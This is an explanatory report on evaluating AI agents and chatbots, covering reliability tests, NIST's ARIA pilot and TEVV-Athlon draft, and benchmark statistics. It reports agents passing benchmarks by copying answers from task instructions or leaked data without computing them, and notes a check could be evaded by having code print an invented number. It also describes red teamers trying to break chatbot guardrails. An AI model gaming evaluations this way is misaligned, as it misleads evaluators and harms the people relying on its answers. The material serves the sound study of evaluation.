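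Another objection is that very accurate agents won't need separate reliability tests, since an agent that never fails is automatically consistent. Rabanser and colleagues agree that this holds for perfect agents, but reply that current agents are far from perfect and that two agents with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways. They think accuracy would have to reach somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999% before reliability stopped mattering for unsupervised, high-stakes work.

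Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) is the group's response to draft guidance on automated benchmarks from NIST, the US standards agency. It urges the agency to make reliability a goal of evaluation in its own right. It asks evaluators to report how much results vary from run to run on each task, and not to present a single run as proof of reliable performance. It also argues that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person but not to act alone. By that reasoning, more errors could be acceptable in the assistant's fast-track recommendations, which a caseworker reviews, than in its answers to residents, which nobody checks.

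### Did the agent earn its pass?

Repeated runs can't solve the problem of leaked benchmark answers, such as those for GAIA. An agent that looks up an answer will score the same as one that works it out, and it may succeed on every run.

Suppose a test asks the assistant to calculate a household's monthly rent support, and the correct amount is $640. One version reads the applicant's file and applies the city's formula. Another writes $640 without opening the file, because that figure is common in the leaflets. Both versions pass because the grader checks only the final number, but the second may still write $640 for a household that should get $585.

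Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, developed a way to check recorded passes for this and other problems. The researchers, at the data company Centific, leave the original score unchanged and report the results of four checks beside it:

- Grading: they rerun the benchmark's own grader on the saved output to see whether it still gives a full pass.
- Source of the answer: they trace each value in the answer to a command the agent ran or a file it read. Values without a source go to an LLM judge, which needs two votes out of three to reject the pass.
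- Honesty: they compare the agent's final message with what the rerun grader found.
- Stability: they run the task five times and see whether every result falls in the same band (pass, partial or fail).

A pass counts as trusted only if it meets all four criteria. The team tested five models on 108 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work such as pricing financial options. They repeated 50 of those tasks with every model, which produced the 84 recorded passes in the table. For Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of 66 command-line tasks, they used five models' runs from a public leaderboard.

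| | Agents' Last Exam | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded passes | 84 | 180 |
| Still standing after the grading check | 50 | 156 |
| After the stability check as well | 34 | 90 |
| After all four checks | 19 (22.6%) | 76 (42.2%) |

Later tests of three newer models on Agents' Last Exam gave a similar result, with 10 of 49 passes surviving.

In one medical task, the benchmark gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol full marks, and rerunning the grader gave the same result. But the agent had copied the answer from the task's instructions when it was supposed to compute it, and it passed three of five repeats. In a finance task, the benchmark also gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 full marks. All 60 values in its answer came from code it had run or data it had read, and it passed all five repeats.

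The check on sources rejected far more runs by some models than by others. Across the 97 tasks that the team could regrade, it rejected 10% of Claude Opus 5's runs and 51% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Most of the rejected answers matched the expected value but had no visible source. A missing source doesn't prove that the agent meant to cheat, and the paper doesn't claim it does.

The team read all 63 flagged runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol and found every flag correct. The check therefore probably raises few false alarms, but it can miss many unearned answers. When the researchers planted such answers in clean runs, it caught 36 of 38 that had no source, but only 2 of 45 that the agent's own code had written into the output. An agent could therefore avoid detection by having a one-line script print the invented number.

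The passes excluded from the 22.6% figure were not necessarily wrong answers. Ten of the 84 passes failed automatically because the team couldn't rerun the graders for those tasks. Without them, the share that survives is 25.7%. The rules can also be too lenient. One of the 19 trusted passes belongs to a Gemini run that got full marks once and then scored zero in all five repeats. It counted as stable because the repeats all had the same score.

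The stability check is also demanding, so an agent can fail it often and still perform fairly well. On Terminal-Bench, the recorded run is the first of the five. A system like version A, with a 90% chance of success on every task, would lose about 34% of its recorded passes because at least one of the next four runs would fail. The real agents lost 38%.

Repeating the check can also change the result. Sediqin and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave unstable results on 25% of tasks in one set of repeats and on 46% in a second set, which used 50 of the same 87 tasks. They acknowledge that five runs are only a sample.

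### Cost, unfamiliar tasks and useful variety

Testing reliability takes many more runs than testing accuracy. The Princeton group reports more than 500 complete benchmark runs for 14 models and two benchmarks, or about 18 for each pairing of model and benchmark. If the city ran a set of 200 test questions 18 times, the model would have to answer about 3,600 questions, and the city would have to repeat the test whenever the vendor changed the model.

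The comment to NIST objects to treating the number of runs as mainly a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. It argues that repeated runs are essential because no single run can measure consistency. That is true, but a team with a limited budget still has to decide how many runs to pay for. *BC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work on business software, uses five runs per task as a compromise between statistical reliability and cost.

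Five successes in five attempts are weak evidence that an assistant is reliable on any one task. An assistant that succeeds only 55% of the time would still succeed in all five attempts about one time in twenty.

There is also a choice between more runs and more questions. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show how each affects the uncertainty of an average score. For *M* tasks with *N* runs of each,

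variance of the average = (variance between tasks + average variance within a task / *N*) / *M*

Both versions have a variance of 0.09 (0.9 × 0.1), but it is all within tasks for version A and all between tasks for version B. If the city asks 200 different questions once each, the standard error is 2.1 percentage points for both, and the scores don't distinguish the versions. Running each question five times cuts version A's error to 0.9 points but leaves version B's at 2.1. Asking 1,000 different questions once each takes the same number of runs and cuts both errors to 0.9, but still doesn't show which version is which.

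The city could reasonably do some of each, asking many different questions once and then repeating those about deadlines, income limits and fast-track review, where an error would do the most harm. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* similarly suggests extra runs where results vary or mistakes matter more.

Milletarì and Kundu point out that running a test more times can't make up for asking the wrong questions. Neither GAIA nor τ-bench covers rent support, and results from one kind of work may not carry over to another. In tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 69% of retail tasks but only 8% of car-insurance tasks. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks cover a narrow range of what agents do, and advise organisations to build tests from their own data.

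Sediqin and colleagues say their method can work with any benchmark that saves the agent's steps and output and has a grader that can be rerun. The city could meet those conditions for a rent-support calculation. Meeting them would be harder for a reply to someone facing eviction, because there is no single correct text to compare the reply with.

Variety can also be useful. A writing assistant that produced the same story every time would be consistent but not very useful. Rabanser and colleagues reply that teams can leave out measures that conflict with a product's purpose, or give them less weight. They single out the consistency of an agent's actions as one such measure, because an agent that can try several routes may cope better when one is blocked.

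The objection is weaker against outcome consistency and pass^k, which depend only on whether each run succeeded. Two different stories can both be successes. Likewise, if the city defines success by the facts in the reply, the housing-aid assistant could explain the income limit differently to every resident and still score 1, as long as it always gave the figure as $52,000.

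## NIST's ARIA pilot: combining prompts, attacks and ordinary use

A reliability test repeats questions that the testers wrote. Once the housing-aid assistant is public, residents will ask questions in their own words, and a few people will try to make it misbehave. The US agency NIST has a programme, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), that tests each application with set prompts, deliberate attacks and ordinary use, then combines the results into a score.

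*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes the programme's pilot, ARIA 0.1. Five organisations submitted seven chatbot applications for one or more of three scenarios. The tasks were harmless, but each stood in for a serious risk.

| Scenario | What the application had to do | What the task stood in for |
|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | Discuss a series without revealing later events | Protecting private, proprietary or dangerous information |
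| Meal Planner | Plan meals around diets, allergies and preferences | Avoiding harmful bias and worse service for some groups |
| Pathfinder | Give travel advice that is factually correct | Avoiding false statements made with confidence |

NIST can test whether a chatbot holds back facts about fictional characters. It does not run evaluations with real personal information, as Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024) explain in *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan*. Using fictional facts removes the dangerous content but keeps the behaviour, such as the ways people try to extract a secret. NIST can also reuse the scenarios for years.

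An application could break its guardrail, the rule on what it may share, by revealing information it should withhold or by failing to provide information it should share. A TV chatbot that refused to discuss any plot would therefore fail.

The stand-ins may not predict the real risks well. Developers train models to refuse questions about weapons, but probably not to keep plot twists secret, so a chatbot that gives away endings might still protect dangerous information. To find out how well the stand-ins predict the real risks, NIST would have to test the same applications on both.

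The meal planner is the least convincing stand-in because it mostly tests whether the chatbot follows a stated requirement, such as a nut allergy the user has mentioned. Bias can occur even when nobody has stated a requirement. The housing-aid assistant could respect every resident's stated needs and still prefer Ms Miller to Ms Warsame for fast-track review.

### Set prompts, red teaming and field testing

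NIST calls the first level of testing "model testing", although it covers the whole application. The pilot report from NIST (2025) lists only 16 prompts: three about television, eight about meals and five about travel. The television prompts set a cut-off at season 4, episode 22 of *Friends*, then ask about the love interests of Chandler and Monica, who become a couple soon afterwards. The meal prompts ask for Fourth of July hamburgers and hot dogs that meet requirements such as being vegetarian, being safe for someone with a nut allergy or costing under $50. NIST assumed that developers had already tested their products thoroughly, and wanted only to confirm that the products worked as claimed.

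The second level was red teaming, in which testers tried to break the guardrails. NIST suggested in its instructions, for example, that they try to get the travel planner to recommend driving from San Diego to Honolulu. Afterwards, the testers reported how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked and how much effort the attacks had taken.

The third level was field testing, which means observing people using a system for ordinary tasks in realistic conditions. Testers first chatted with an application about any topic they liked. Then, in each scenario, they chose their own series, diet or trip and kept chatting until they felt they had the information they needed. In a questionnaire, they reported how helpful, accurate and complete they found the information, whether they trusted the application, and how likely they were to watch the show, cook the meal or take the trip.

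Set prompts can't measure what people will do with an answer. Schwartz, Waters and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* that evaluators need to know what a system produces, and also whether people will see the output, how they will understand it and what they will do next.

Suppose a resident earning $50,000 takes part in a field test of the housing-aid assistant, and it gives her the outdated income limit of $48,000. She doesn't know the limit has changed, so she rates the answer as helpful and accurate, then says she is very unlikely to apply for aid. Her ratings don't reveal the error, but a caseworker who reads the conversation and her questionnaire can see both the error and its likely effect.

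ARIA used a similar combination. Testers rated the conversations, and trained annotators read them. *Real-World AI Evaluation Design and Planning*, by Briggs, Westling and Skeadas, also proposes field testing and red teaming to study AI where people use it.

Field testing is expensive, so samples tend to be small. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025), a paper by members of the ARIA team, reports 19 field testers and 51 red teamers. If a fault affects 1% of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in 19 independent conversations is 1 − 0.99¹⁹, or about 17%. Field testing is therefore better suited to finding common misunderstandings than rare dangerous answers.

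The conditions were also only partly realistic. Testers had nothing at stake when planning an imagined trip, whereas a resident facing eviction may be frightened or in a hurry. And the questionnaire recorded what people intended to do, which may differ from what they would do.

### From 508 dialogues to guardrail labels

Seven annotators made 1,582 annotations on 508 dialogues. Most (964) assessed risk, including whether the application had violated its guardrail. Another 391 concerned how useful and up to date the information was. The rest covered the style of the replies (100), the quality of the content (65) and how the conversation went (62).

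NIST published the guardrail labels before and after calibration.

| Did the application violate its guardrail? | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 185 | 49 |
| No | 445 | 218 |
| Unable to determine | 111 | 0 |
| No determination, because of the answer to an earlier question | 223 | 0 |
| Total | 964 | 267 |

Calibration is meant to make annotators apply the same definitions in the same way. NIST's training slides, *ARIA Annotation*, place calibration and feedback to annotators between labeling and a quality check. After calibration in the pilot, only definite answers remained. The share of violations among definite answers fell from 29% (185 of 630) to 18% (49 of 267).

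The totals don't show why the share fell. Annotators may have changed their minds after discussing the definitions, several labels for one dialogue may have become a single agreed label, or difficult cases may have dropped out. The first two would probably make the result more trustworthy. Losing difficult cases could make the applications look safer than they were, because those cases may include many real violations.

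A company that allowed violations in up to 20% of dialogues would have failed the applications before calibration and passed them afterwards. Neither the uncalibrated nor the calibrated percentage estimates how often ordinary users would see a violation, because the labels include dialogues in which red teamers were trying to cause one. Both percentages also count leaks and needless refusals together, although these problems need opposite fixes.

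### Building a score with a measurement tree

NIST turned the annotations and questionnaires into scores with measurement trees. Greenberg and colleagues define a measurement tree as a branching structure with the raw data at the ends of the branches. Each point above the data summarises the points directly below it, using a rule the designer chooses.

The simplest example is a tree with four observations, 1, 3, 2 and 2, grouped into two pairs. Taking the average at each step gives both pairs and the whole tree a score of 2. Taking the maximum gives the pairs scores of 3 and 2, and the whole tree a score of 3. Unlike an ordinary average, the tree keeps the intermediate results, so a reader can trace the final number back to the data.

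NIST built its measuring instrument, the Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx), from these trees. Contextual robustness means that a system continues to perform well across different real-world settings and user expectations. The pilot scored only one construct, validity and reliability, which is roughly whether the application dependably does what its intended use requires.

NIST converted each answer from an annotator or tester to a scale from 0 to 10, where higher means more risk. Greenberg and colleagues give the rules for combining them:

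1. Summarise all the answers to each question, such as whether the application violated its guardrail.
2. Combine the questions into one score from annotators and one from testers.
3. Average those two scores to get a result for each level of testing. Model testing has only an annotator score, because typically a single engineer ran the scripts.
4. Take the highest of the three levels as the overall score.

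The first two steps use the mean, or in some field-testing cases the median. NIST published three examples, and the last row of the table shows the result if the fourth step took an average instead.

| | A: travel | B: television | C: meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming, annotators | 3.52 | 3.75 | 3.74 |
| Red teaming, testers | 2.24 | 3.34 | 3.05 |
| Red teaming, combined | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
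| Field testing, annotators | 3.06 | 3.58 | 3.56 |
| Field testing, testers | 1.67 | 5.00 | 2.03 |
| Field testing, combined | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| **Published score (highest level)** | **2.88** | **4.29** | **6.30** |
| Average of the three levels | 1.99 | 3.38 | 4.16 |

Application A scores (3.52 + 2.24) / 2 = 2.88 in red teaming, (3.06 + 1.67) / 2, or about 2.36, in field testing, and 0.72 in model testing. The red teaming score is the highest, so it sets the overall score.

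Application A scored highest in red teaming, B in field testing and C in model testing. This supports using all three levels of testing, since a team that used only set prompts would have given B 2.29 instead of 4.29. But NIST warns against comparing the columns because each application does a different task, so the table doesn't show that the travel planner is safer than the meal planner.

The tree can help a team decide where to look for a fault. Application C's 6.30 is the average of its scores on five questions, and that number alone doesn't show that the worst results were for basic functionality (9.00) and the quality of the replies (7.00).

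But the tree doesn't show why field testers gave application C a much better score than annotators gave it in model testing. Greenberg and colleagues offer three explanations. Users may have missed faults that annotators noticed, the application may handle isolated automated prompts badly, or the prompts may not resemble real use. One of the eight meal prompts is a complaint that the ingredients don't include cheese, which makes little sense outside a conversation, so an application that received it on its own could hardly have given a good reply.

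### What the maximum and the average hide

Taking the maximum stops a good result at one level of testing from offsetting a bad result at another. Application C scored 6.30 in model testing, but averaging the levels would give it an overall score of 4.16. If a company had set its threshold at 5, the application would pass under the average and fail under the maximum.

However, the maximum depends only on the highest-scoring level. Application B would score 4.29 overall whether its other two levels scored 0 or 4.29. A developer could greatly improve an application's resistance to attacks without changing its overall score.

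Taking the maximum also tends to exaggerate risk when measurements are noisy. If an application's true score is 3 at all three levels, and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest measured score will average about 3.85. Application C's overall score is especially uncertain because it depends on high scores from small samples.

Averaging scores lower in the tree, before the maximum is taken, can hide serious faults. In red teaming, annotators gave application B a score of 5.40 for guardrail violations. Averaging this with the scores for eight other questions, including whether the dialogue seemed natural, reduced it to 3.75.

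If the annotators had instead given it 10 for guardrail violations, the worst possible result, and nothing else had changed, their score would have risen to about 4.26 and the combined red-teaming score to 3.80. Field testing would still have been the highest-scoring level, so the published overall score would have stayed at 4.29, even though the TV scenario is meant to test whether the chatbot can protect information. The overall score would have risen to about 5.5 if the red teamers had also reported that every attack worked and that question had scored 10 too.

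Application B's overall score reflects users' lukewarm opinions more than spoilers. The field testers' results were 5.00 (the middle of the scale) for unhelpfulness, incompleteness and dissatisfaction, 1.67 for inaccuracy, and 0 for revealing spoilers.

The score also depends on whether those five results are summarized by their median or their mean. The median is 5.00, which matches the published tester score, but the mean is 3.33. Using the mean would reduce the field-testing score to 3.46, make red teaming the highest-scoring level, and lower the overall score from 4.29 to 3.55.

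### Should there be one trust score?

There is a good case for combining the evidence, because a company has to make one decision about releasing a product. A committee that weighs twenty results by instinct is also combining them, but a published tree at least lets other people check the calculation and object to particular steps.

Putting results on the same scale does not make them equally serious. The red teamers' score for each application averages its scores on two questions, how many attacks succeeded and how relevant the replies were. Application C scored 1.89 on the first and 4.20 on the second, for an average of 3.05. Under this rule, one point of relevance can make up for one point of successful attacks. Averaging the housing-aid assistant's results would similarly imply that enough polite replies can make up for a wrong appeal deadline.

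Weights would make such trade-offs explicit, and NIST plans to explore them. But someone still has to choose the weights, which means deciding how many rude replies are as bad as one missed appeal. That decision depends on what the city owes its residents, and more data can't settle it.

Greenberg and colleagues also define a stricter comparison that needs no weights. If two trees have the same structure and rules, one ranks as lower risk only if it does at least as well at every point. Often neither tree meets this condition. Application A has the lowest overall score, but its field testers gave it the worst result for inaccuracy, at 3.33 compared with 1.67 for B and 2.03 for C. Even if all three had done the same task, the rule would not have ranked A ahead of B or C.

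This is a fair way to compare two products, but it may not help a city choose between them. A new version of the assistant will probably do slightly worse on something, and the city wouldn't want to reject it over a trivial loss in politeness.

NIST leaves the organisation to decide whether a score is acceptable. Schwartz and colleagues state in the programme's design document that the agency does not define thresholds, so neither 2.88 nor 6.30 is a pass or a fail. In GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, Mark Przybocki, who heads NIST's Information Access Division, says that a single number is "often insufficient" for systems this complex. According to the article, ARIA is not a certification programme, and later versions will let agencies and industries fit the scores to their own tolerance for risk.

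The city would do better to use a tree as an organised record of its results than to base its release decision on the overall score at the top. Before any averaging, it could apply pass/fail requirements to a few individual points, such as wrong deadlines and bias in recommendations. The overall score could then help with smaller decisions, such as choosing between two acceptable versions.

### Limits of the pilot and what followed

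Good results are hard to interpret because the pilot used so few prompts. Application A scored 0 for risk on three of the five model-testing questions, but the five travel prompts were too few to rule out even a high failure rate.

The published scores also have no estimates of uncertainty, so readers can't tell whether the gap between application B's 4.29 in field testing and 3.55 in red teaming is due to chance. Greenberg and colleagues accept that, for now, the trees are better for describing systems than for comparing them, and they are considering several statistical methods for adding uncertainty estimates.

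Scoring only validity and reliability leaves out much of what people mean by trustworthiness. The meal-planning scenario was a proxy for harmful bias, but application C's score of 6.30 combines all users, so it doesn't show whether people with one kind of diet got worse advice than people with another.

After testing finished, NIST also chose which annotation and questionnaire items would count towards the construct. The field-testing score, for example, left out the questions about trust and about what people intended to do. Choosing afterwards may be reasonable in a first attempt, but it makes it easier to pick items or rules that suit the results. NIST intends to make these choices at the design stage in future evaluations.

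The programme has since changed direction. In 2024, AFCEA, a professional association for military communications, published NIST's plan to add more scenarios and continue evaluations in spring 2025. In June 2026, however, NIST's resource page, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI*, still covered only the 0.1 pilot, with no sign of a second round.

NIST now seems more interested in helping others run such evaluations. In March, slides by NIST (2026) described ARIA as a source of resources for organisations that want to evaluate their own systems. On 18 September 2026, NIST published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which sets out the components of an ARIA-style evaluation. It had released a broader draft framework in August, announced in NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026).

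The agency still runs its own evaluations. In July, NIST (2026) launched AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which began with three tests and results from one model. AITE keeps its test data secret so that developers can't train on it, and plans a public leaderboard with measures of uncertainty, which the ARIA pilot lacked. However, AITE tests models on fixed datasets and does not observe people using applications.

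## NIST's TEVV-Athlon draft and the standards around it

NIST published the TEVV-Athlon framework (AI 200-2) as a public draft on 7 August 2026 and accepted comments until 6 October. The framework leaves each organisation to design its own evaluation, whereas the earlier ARIA pilot put every application through the same three levels of testing. NIST intends the framework for any kind of AI system, from simple statistical models to agents.

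TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. NIST's *Outline* (2025), a plan for a separate standard on TEVV, defines the four terms differently, though people often use them interchangeably.

| Term | Meaning | In the housing-aid assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Finding out, by a documented method, whether or how far something meets a set of criteria | The city compares three vendors' assistants |
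| Verification | An evaluation of whether a product meets its specification | The developer confirms that the assistant answers from the city's leaflets, as the contract requires |
| Validation | An evaluation of whether a product meets the needs of its intended use | The city checks that residents get the right advice about rent support |
| Testing | A strictly specified, repeatable procedure for measuring a characteristic | The team scores the replies to 200 set questions |

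An assistant that repeats the $48,000 income limit from the old leaflet could pass verification, because the contract told the developer to use the leaflets, but it would fail validation, since residents need the current limit of $52,000. A developer can verify a product alone, but validation also requires knowledge of the users and their needs, which the city has here.

By these definitions, caseworkers who read conversations and note what troubles them are evaluating the assistant but not testing it. The definitions may still change, since NIST also asked for comments on them in the TEVV-Athlon draft.

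### The four stages

A TEVV-Athlon is an assessment that an organisation builds from Events, Tools and Blocks. The organisation uses Events and Tools to test the system and produce data on Blocks, which relate to the concepts it wants to measure. For the housing-aid assistant, an Event could be a session in which residents try it, a Tool could be the questionnaire they fill in, and a Block could be whether they know what to do next.

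*NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026), by a risk and compliance consultant, explains that the work has four stages. The plan and results below are invented to show how the city might use the stages.

In the first stage, articulate and organise, the city states its objectives and arranges the evaluation around them. Its main objective might be that nobody who qualifies for aid misses out because of the assistant. This objective is more useful than "the assistant should be accurate", because it makes the team think about what residents do after reading a reply.

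The second stage is to define and construct. The team decides what to measure and how.

| Concept | Block | Event | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice | Errors in income limits and deadlines | The assistant answers 300 set questions | A script that compares each figure with the council's current rules |
| Useful advice | Whether residents know their next step | Thirty residents ask about their own situation | A questionnaire, marked by a caseworker |
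| Fair recommendations | Recommendations that change with the name | The assistant processes 500 pairs of files | A script that compares the two recommendations |

In the third stage, apply and measure, the team runs the Events and collects the data. Suppose the assistant gets 297 of the 300 figures right, 21 of the 30 residents can name their correct next step, and the 500 pairs of files show the same signs of bias as the earlier name-swapping test.

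The last stage is to synthesise and interrogate, which means working out what the results support and questioning them. Despite the 99% score for figures, nine of the 30 residents didn't know what to do. The team reads their conversations and finds that seven of them had received correct figures, but the assistant hadn't told them that joint tenants must apply together. The team now knows what to fix, but it can't say how common the problem is, because with only 30 residents the true share who would know their next step could be between about 52% and 83%. The city might then release the assistant for questions about limits and deadlines, hold back the fast-track recommendations, and record that nobody has tried the assistant in any language except English.

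Marks points out that a good evaluation may produce an uncomfortable answer like this one, where a product does well under some conditions and there is too little evidence to judge it under others. Before relying on any result, he would ask what the organisation wanted to learn, why it chose these measurements, which assumptions or limitations affected the results, and what it didn't test.

The method gives a team less to start from than Singapore's Starter Kit, which supplies five risks and suggests how many prompts to use. It also depends heavily on the first stage. If reducing calls to its phone line were the city's only objective, the city could complete all four stages carefully and never measure fairness. NIST illustrates the framework with an example it constructed for the draft, which can show how to follow the stages but not whether organisations make better decisions by following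 them.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. According to Marks, NIST applies the law to AI in the draft, warning that a system tuned for a benchmark may not do as well in the real world. Gasser (2026) argues in *AI's Measurement Trap* that the people who assess AI products work under the same competitive pressures as the companies that make them, which can lead to a model that excels at the test without becoming safer or more useful.

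Suppose the housing-aid assistant answers 170 of 200 test questions correctly (85%). The team works through the failures one by one until the assistant answers 196 correctly (98%). On 200 new questions by the same writers, it answers 174 correctly (87%). The new questions are enough to reveal that most of the improvement applies only to questions the team had already seen.

New test questions won't help if the metric no longer measures what the city wants. Suppose the team is aiming for a high groundedness score and tells the assistant to copy its sentences straight from the leaflets. The documents now support every claim, on both old and new questions, so the score is perfect. But a resident who asks whether her lodger's wages count towards the income limit gets a paragraph defining "household income" that doesn't mention lodgers. To discover this fault, the city needs different evidence,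 such as observations of residents using the assistant. This is the best reason for NIST's advice to combine several kinds of evaluation and include testing in real conditions.

Marks adds that organisations could do the same to the framework. In his experience of cybersecurity assessments, questions turn into checkboxes over time, and people become good at proving they completed an assessment without proving they assessed the right risk. A city could likewise hold its Events, fill in its Blocks and file the report while learning very little.

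### Should there be a standard list of tests?

NIST does not give organisations a list of tests that every system must pass. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), a notice from the body that coordinates American standards, presents this as an alternative to one-size-fits-all tests. The case for it is that products, uses and risks differ too much. A test of whether a chatbot gives the right income limit is useless for a hospital's summariser, and NIST's *SI measurement and evaluation* makes the general point that each quality, such as accuracy or privacy, needs its own set of measurements, which can change with the context. (SI is short for "super intelligence", the page's name for AI.)

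NIST gives further reasons in its outline for the TEVV standard. Methods are changing too fast to be set in a standard. The knowledge needed to choose tests is also scattered, because a model's developer seldom knows how a customer will use it and the customer doesn't know how the model works. Nobody can test every situation either. If the assistant handles ten kinds of request in four languages for five types of household and three types of tenancy, there are 600 combinations, and testing each with 50 prompts would take 30,000 prompts.

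The main argument against flexibility is that it makes results hard to compare. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) proposes standardised tools and metrics for this reason. Suppose two vendors offer the city a housing-aid assistant, and each has run its own TEVV-Athlon. One reports 99% accuracy on 100 easy questions, and the other reports 91% on 500 questions that include joint tenancies and appeals. The second product may well be better, but the city can't tell from the reports. A vendor could also deliberately run a weak evaluation and truthfully advertise that it had followed NIST's framework.

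Marks accepts that auditors, executives and regulators have good reasons to want consistency, but thinks flexibility is part of the framework's value. His four questions would help a buyer recognise a weak evaluation if the vendor answers them and the buyer has the expertise to judge the answers, but many small cities lack that expertise.

Organisations with similar products could get much of the benefit of both approaches by sharing some of their tests. For example, a group of cities could agree on a common set of questions about appeals, deadlines and joint tenancies. Each city would supply the answers under its own rules and could add Events for its own residents. This would fit within NIST's framework, but somebody would have to organise it and keep the questions secret from developers.

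NIST said it may release the comments on the draft. Industry responses to the earlier outline generally favoured flexibility. TechNet (2025), a trade association whose members include leading AI developers, welcomed an overarching framework. The Frontier Model Forum, in *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), asked for separate, detailed guidance on advanced general-purpose AI, the kind of model that many developers of LLM applications pay to use. Both organisations speak for companies that would bear the cost of compulsory tests, which is a reason to seek other views too.

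### Civil-rights groups on the benchmark guidance

Two companion documents deal with narrower questions. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation released a draft of the first, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026. It covers automated benchmarks for language models and agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes it as voluntary guidance for technical staff, in three parts: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results.

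NIST accepts that automated benchmarks can't meet every objective, but considers them particularly useful when an organisation is short of time, expertise or money. In its guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) also values this kind of evaluation, because evaluators can process large numbers of results and test different models in the same way.

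The criticism most relevant to the housing-aid assistant comes from the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), an American civil-rights organisation, and 17 other groups. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) draws on a trial in which NFHA applied the draft guidance to several language models that recommended homes to buyers. NFHA was looking for racial bias and for steering, which means directing buyers towards or away from neighbourhoods because of the buyers' race.

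NFHA concluded that the decisions with the highest stakes come in the first part of the guidance, where the evaluator decides what to measure and why. A team can run a benchmark flawlessly and still miss discrimination if it never set out to look for it. The groups therefore want evaluators in areas such as housing, lending and employment to check for two things:

- disparate treatment, which means different outputs for people in different protected groups when everything else is the same;
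- disparate impact, which means worse outcomes for one group even though the system applies the same process to everyone.

The city's test with pairs of files addresses the first, and its comparison of recommendation rates addresses the second. The groups also want legal and compliance staff to help set the objectives, and evaluators to document whether a chosen benchmark can detect discrimination. They point out that developers often optimise for whatever an evaluation framework measures, which can make a measure less reliable (Goodhart's law) and also means that developers may neglect anything the framework leaves out. Princeton University, commenting on the same draft, also asked for an extra objective, in its case reliability.

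Staff who audited the trial's raw data by hand found invented content and broken prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed. NFHA also warns that the supplier of an LLM judge can withdraw the model, which breaks the evaluation that depends on it. The city could prepare by keeping its human-labelled replies and using them to check a replacement judge.

The letter gives no figures from the trial, so readers can't tell how often the automated scoring failed or how biased the models were. Its main argument doesn't depend on those figures, because even careful scoring can't reveal a harm that the test doesn't cover. A more serious problem is that the groups ask NIST to "require" several of these steps, but the guidance is voluntary. It can still make omitting a bias test look like a departure from good practice. The groups also ask NIST to recommend what to do when an evaluation finds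 harm, which would help teams like the one at the case-management company that had no plan for a bad score.

### Accuracy on these questions and on others like them

The other companion, AI 800-3, is a finished report from February 2026 on benchmark statistics. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) separate two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in a benchmark, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions.

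Suppose the city compares two assistants on 200 questions, and each assistant always gives the same answer to the same question.

| | Second assistant right | Second assistant wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assistant right | 172 | 8 | 180 |
| First assistant wrong | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Total | 188 | 12 | 200 |

The benchmark accuracies are 90% and 94%. Neither figure is uncertain, because running the test again would give the same result. The second assistant is definitely better on these 200 questions.

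But residents will ask other questions. If the 200 are a random sample of a larger population, the standard error of the first assistant's generalized accuracy is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or about 2.1 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 86% to 94%. The assistants disagree on 24 questions, and the second wins 16 of those. The standard error of the four-point gap between them is

√(24 − 8² / 200) / 200 ≈ 0.024

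so the 95% interval for the gap runs from about −1 to 9 points. The second assistant is probably better on the wider population too, but the city can't be sure.

The earlier formula for the variance of an average score suits generalized accuracy because it includes both the variation between tasks and the variation from run to run. For benchmark accuracy, the tasks are fixed, so only the variation from run to run counts.

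Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading models on three widely used benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning), and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in several languages). The usual way to calculate uncertainty divides the standard deviation of the scores by the square root of the number of questions. NIST's *New Report* explains that the resulting intervals are too wide for benchmark accuracy, which covers only the benchmark's own questions, but valid for generalized accuracy, which covers the wider population of questions. Some pairs of models differed clearly in benchmark accuracy, although the evidence did not show a difference in generalized accuracy.

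The researchers also tried generalized linear mixed models, a standard technique in other fields that estimates how able each model is and how difficult each question is. In a simple version,

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = ability − difficulty

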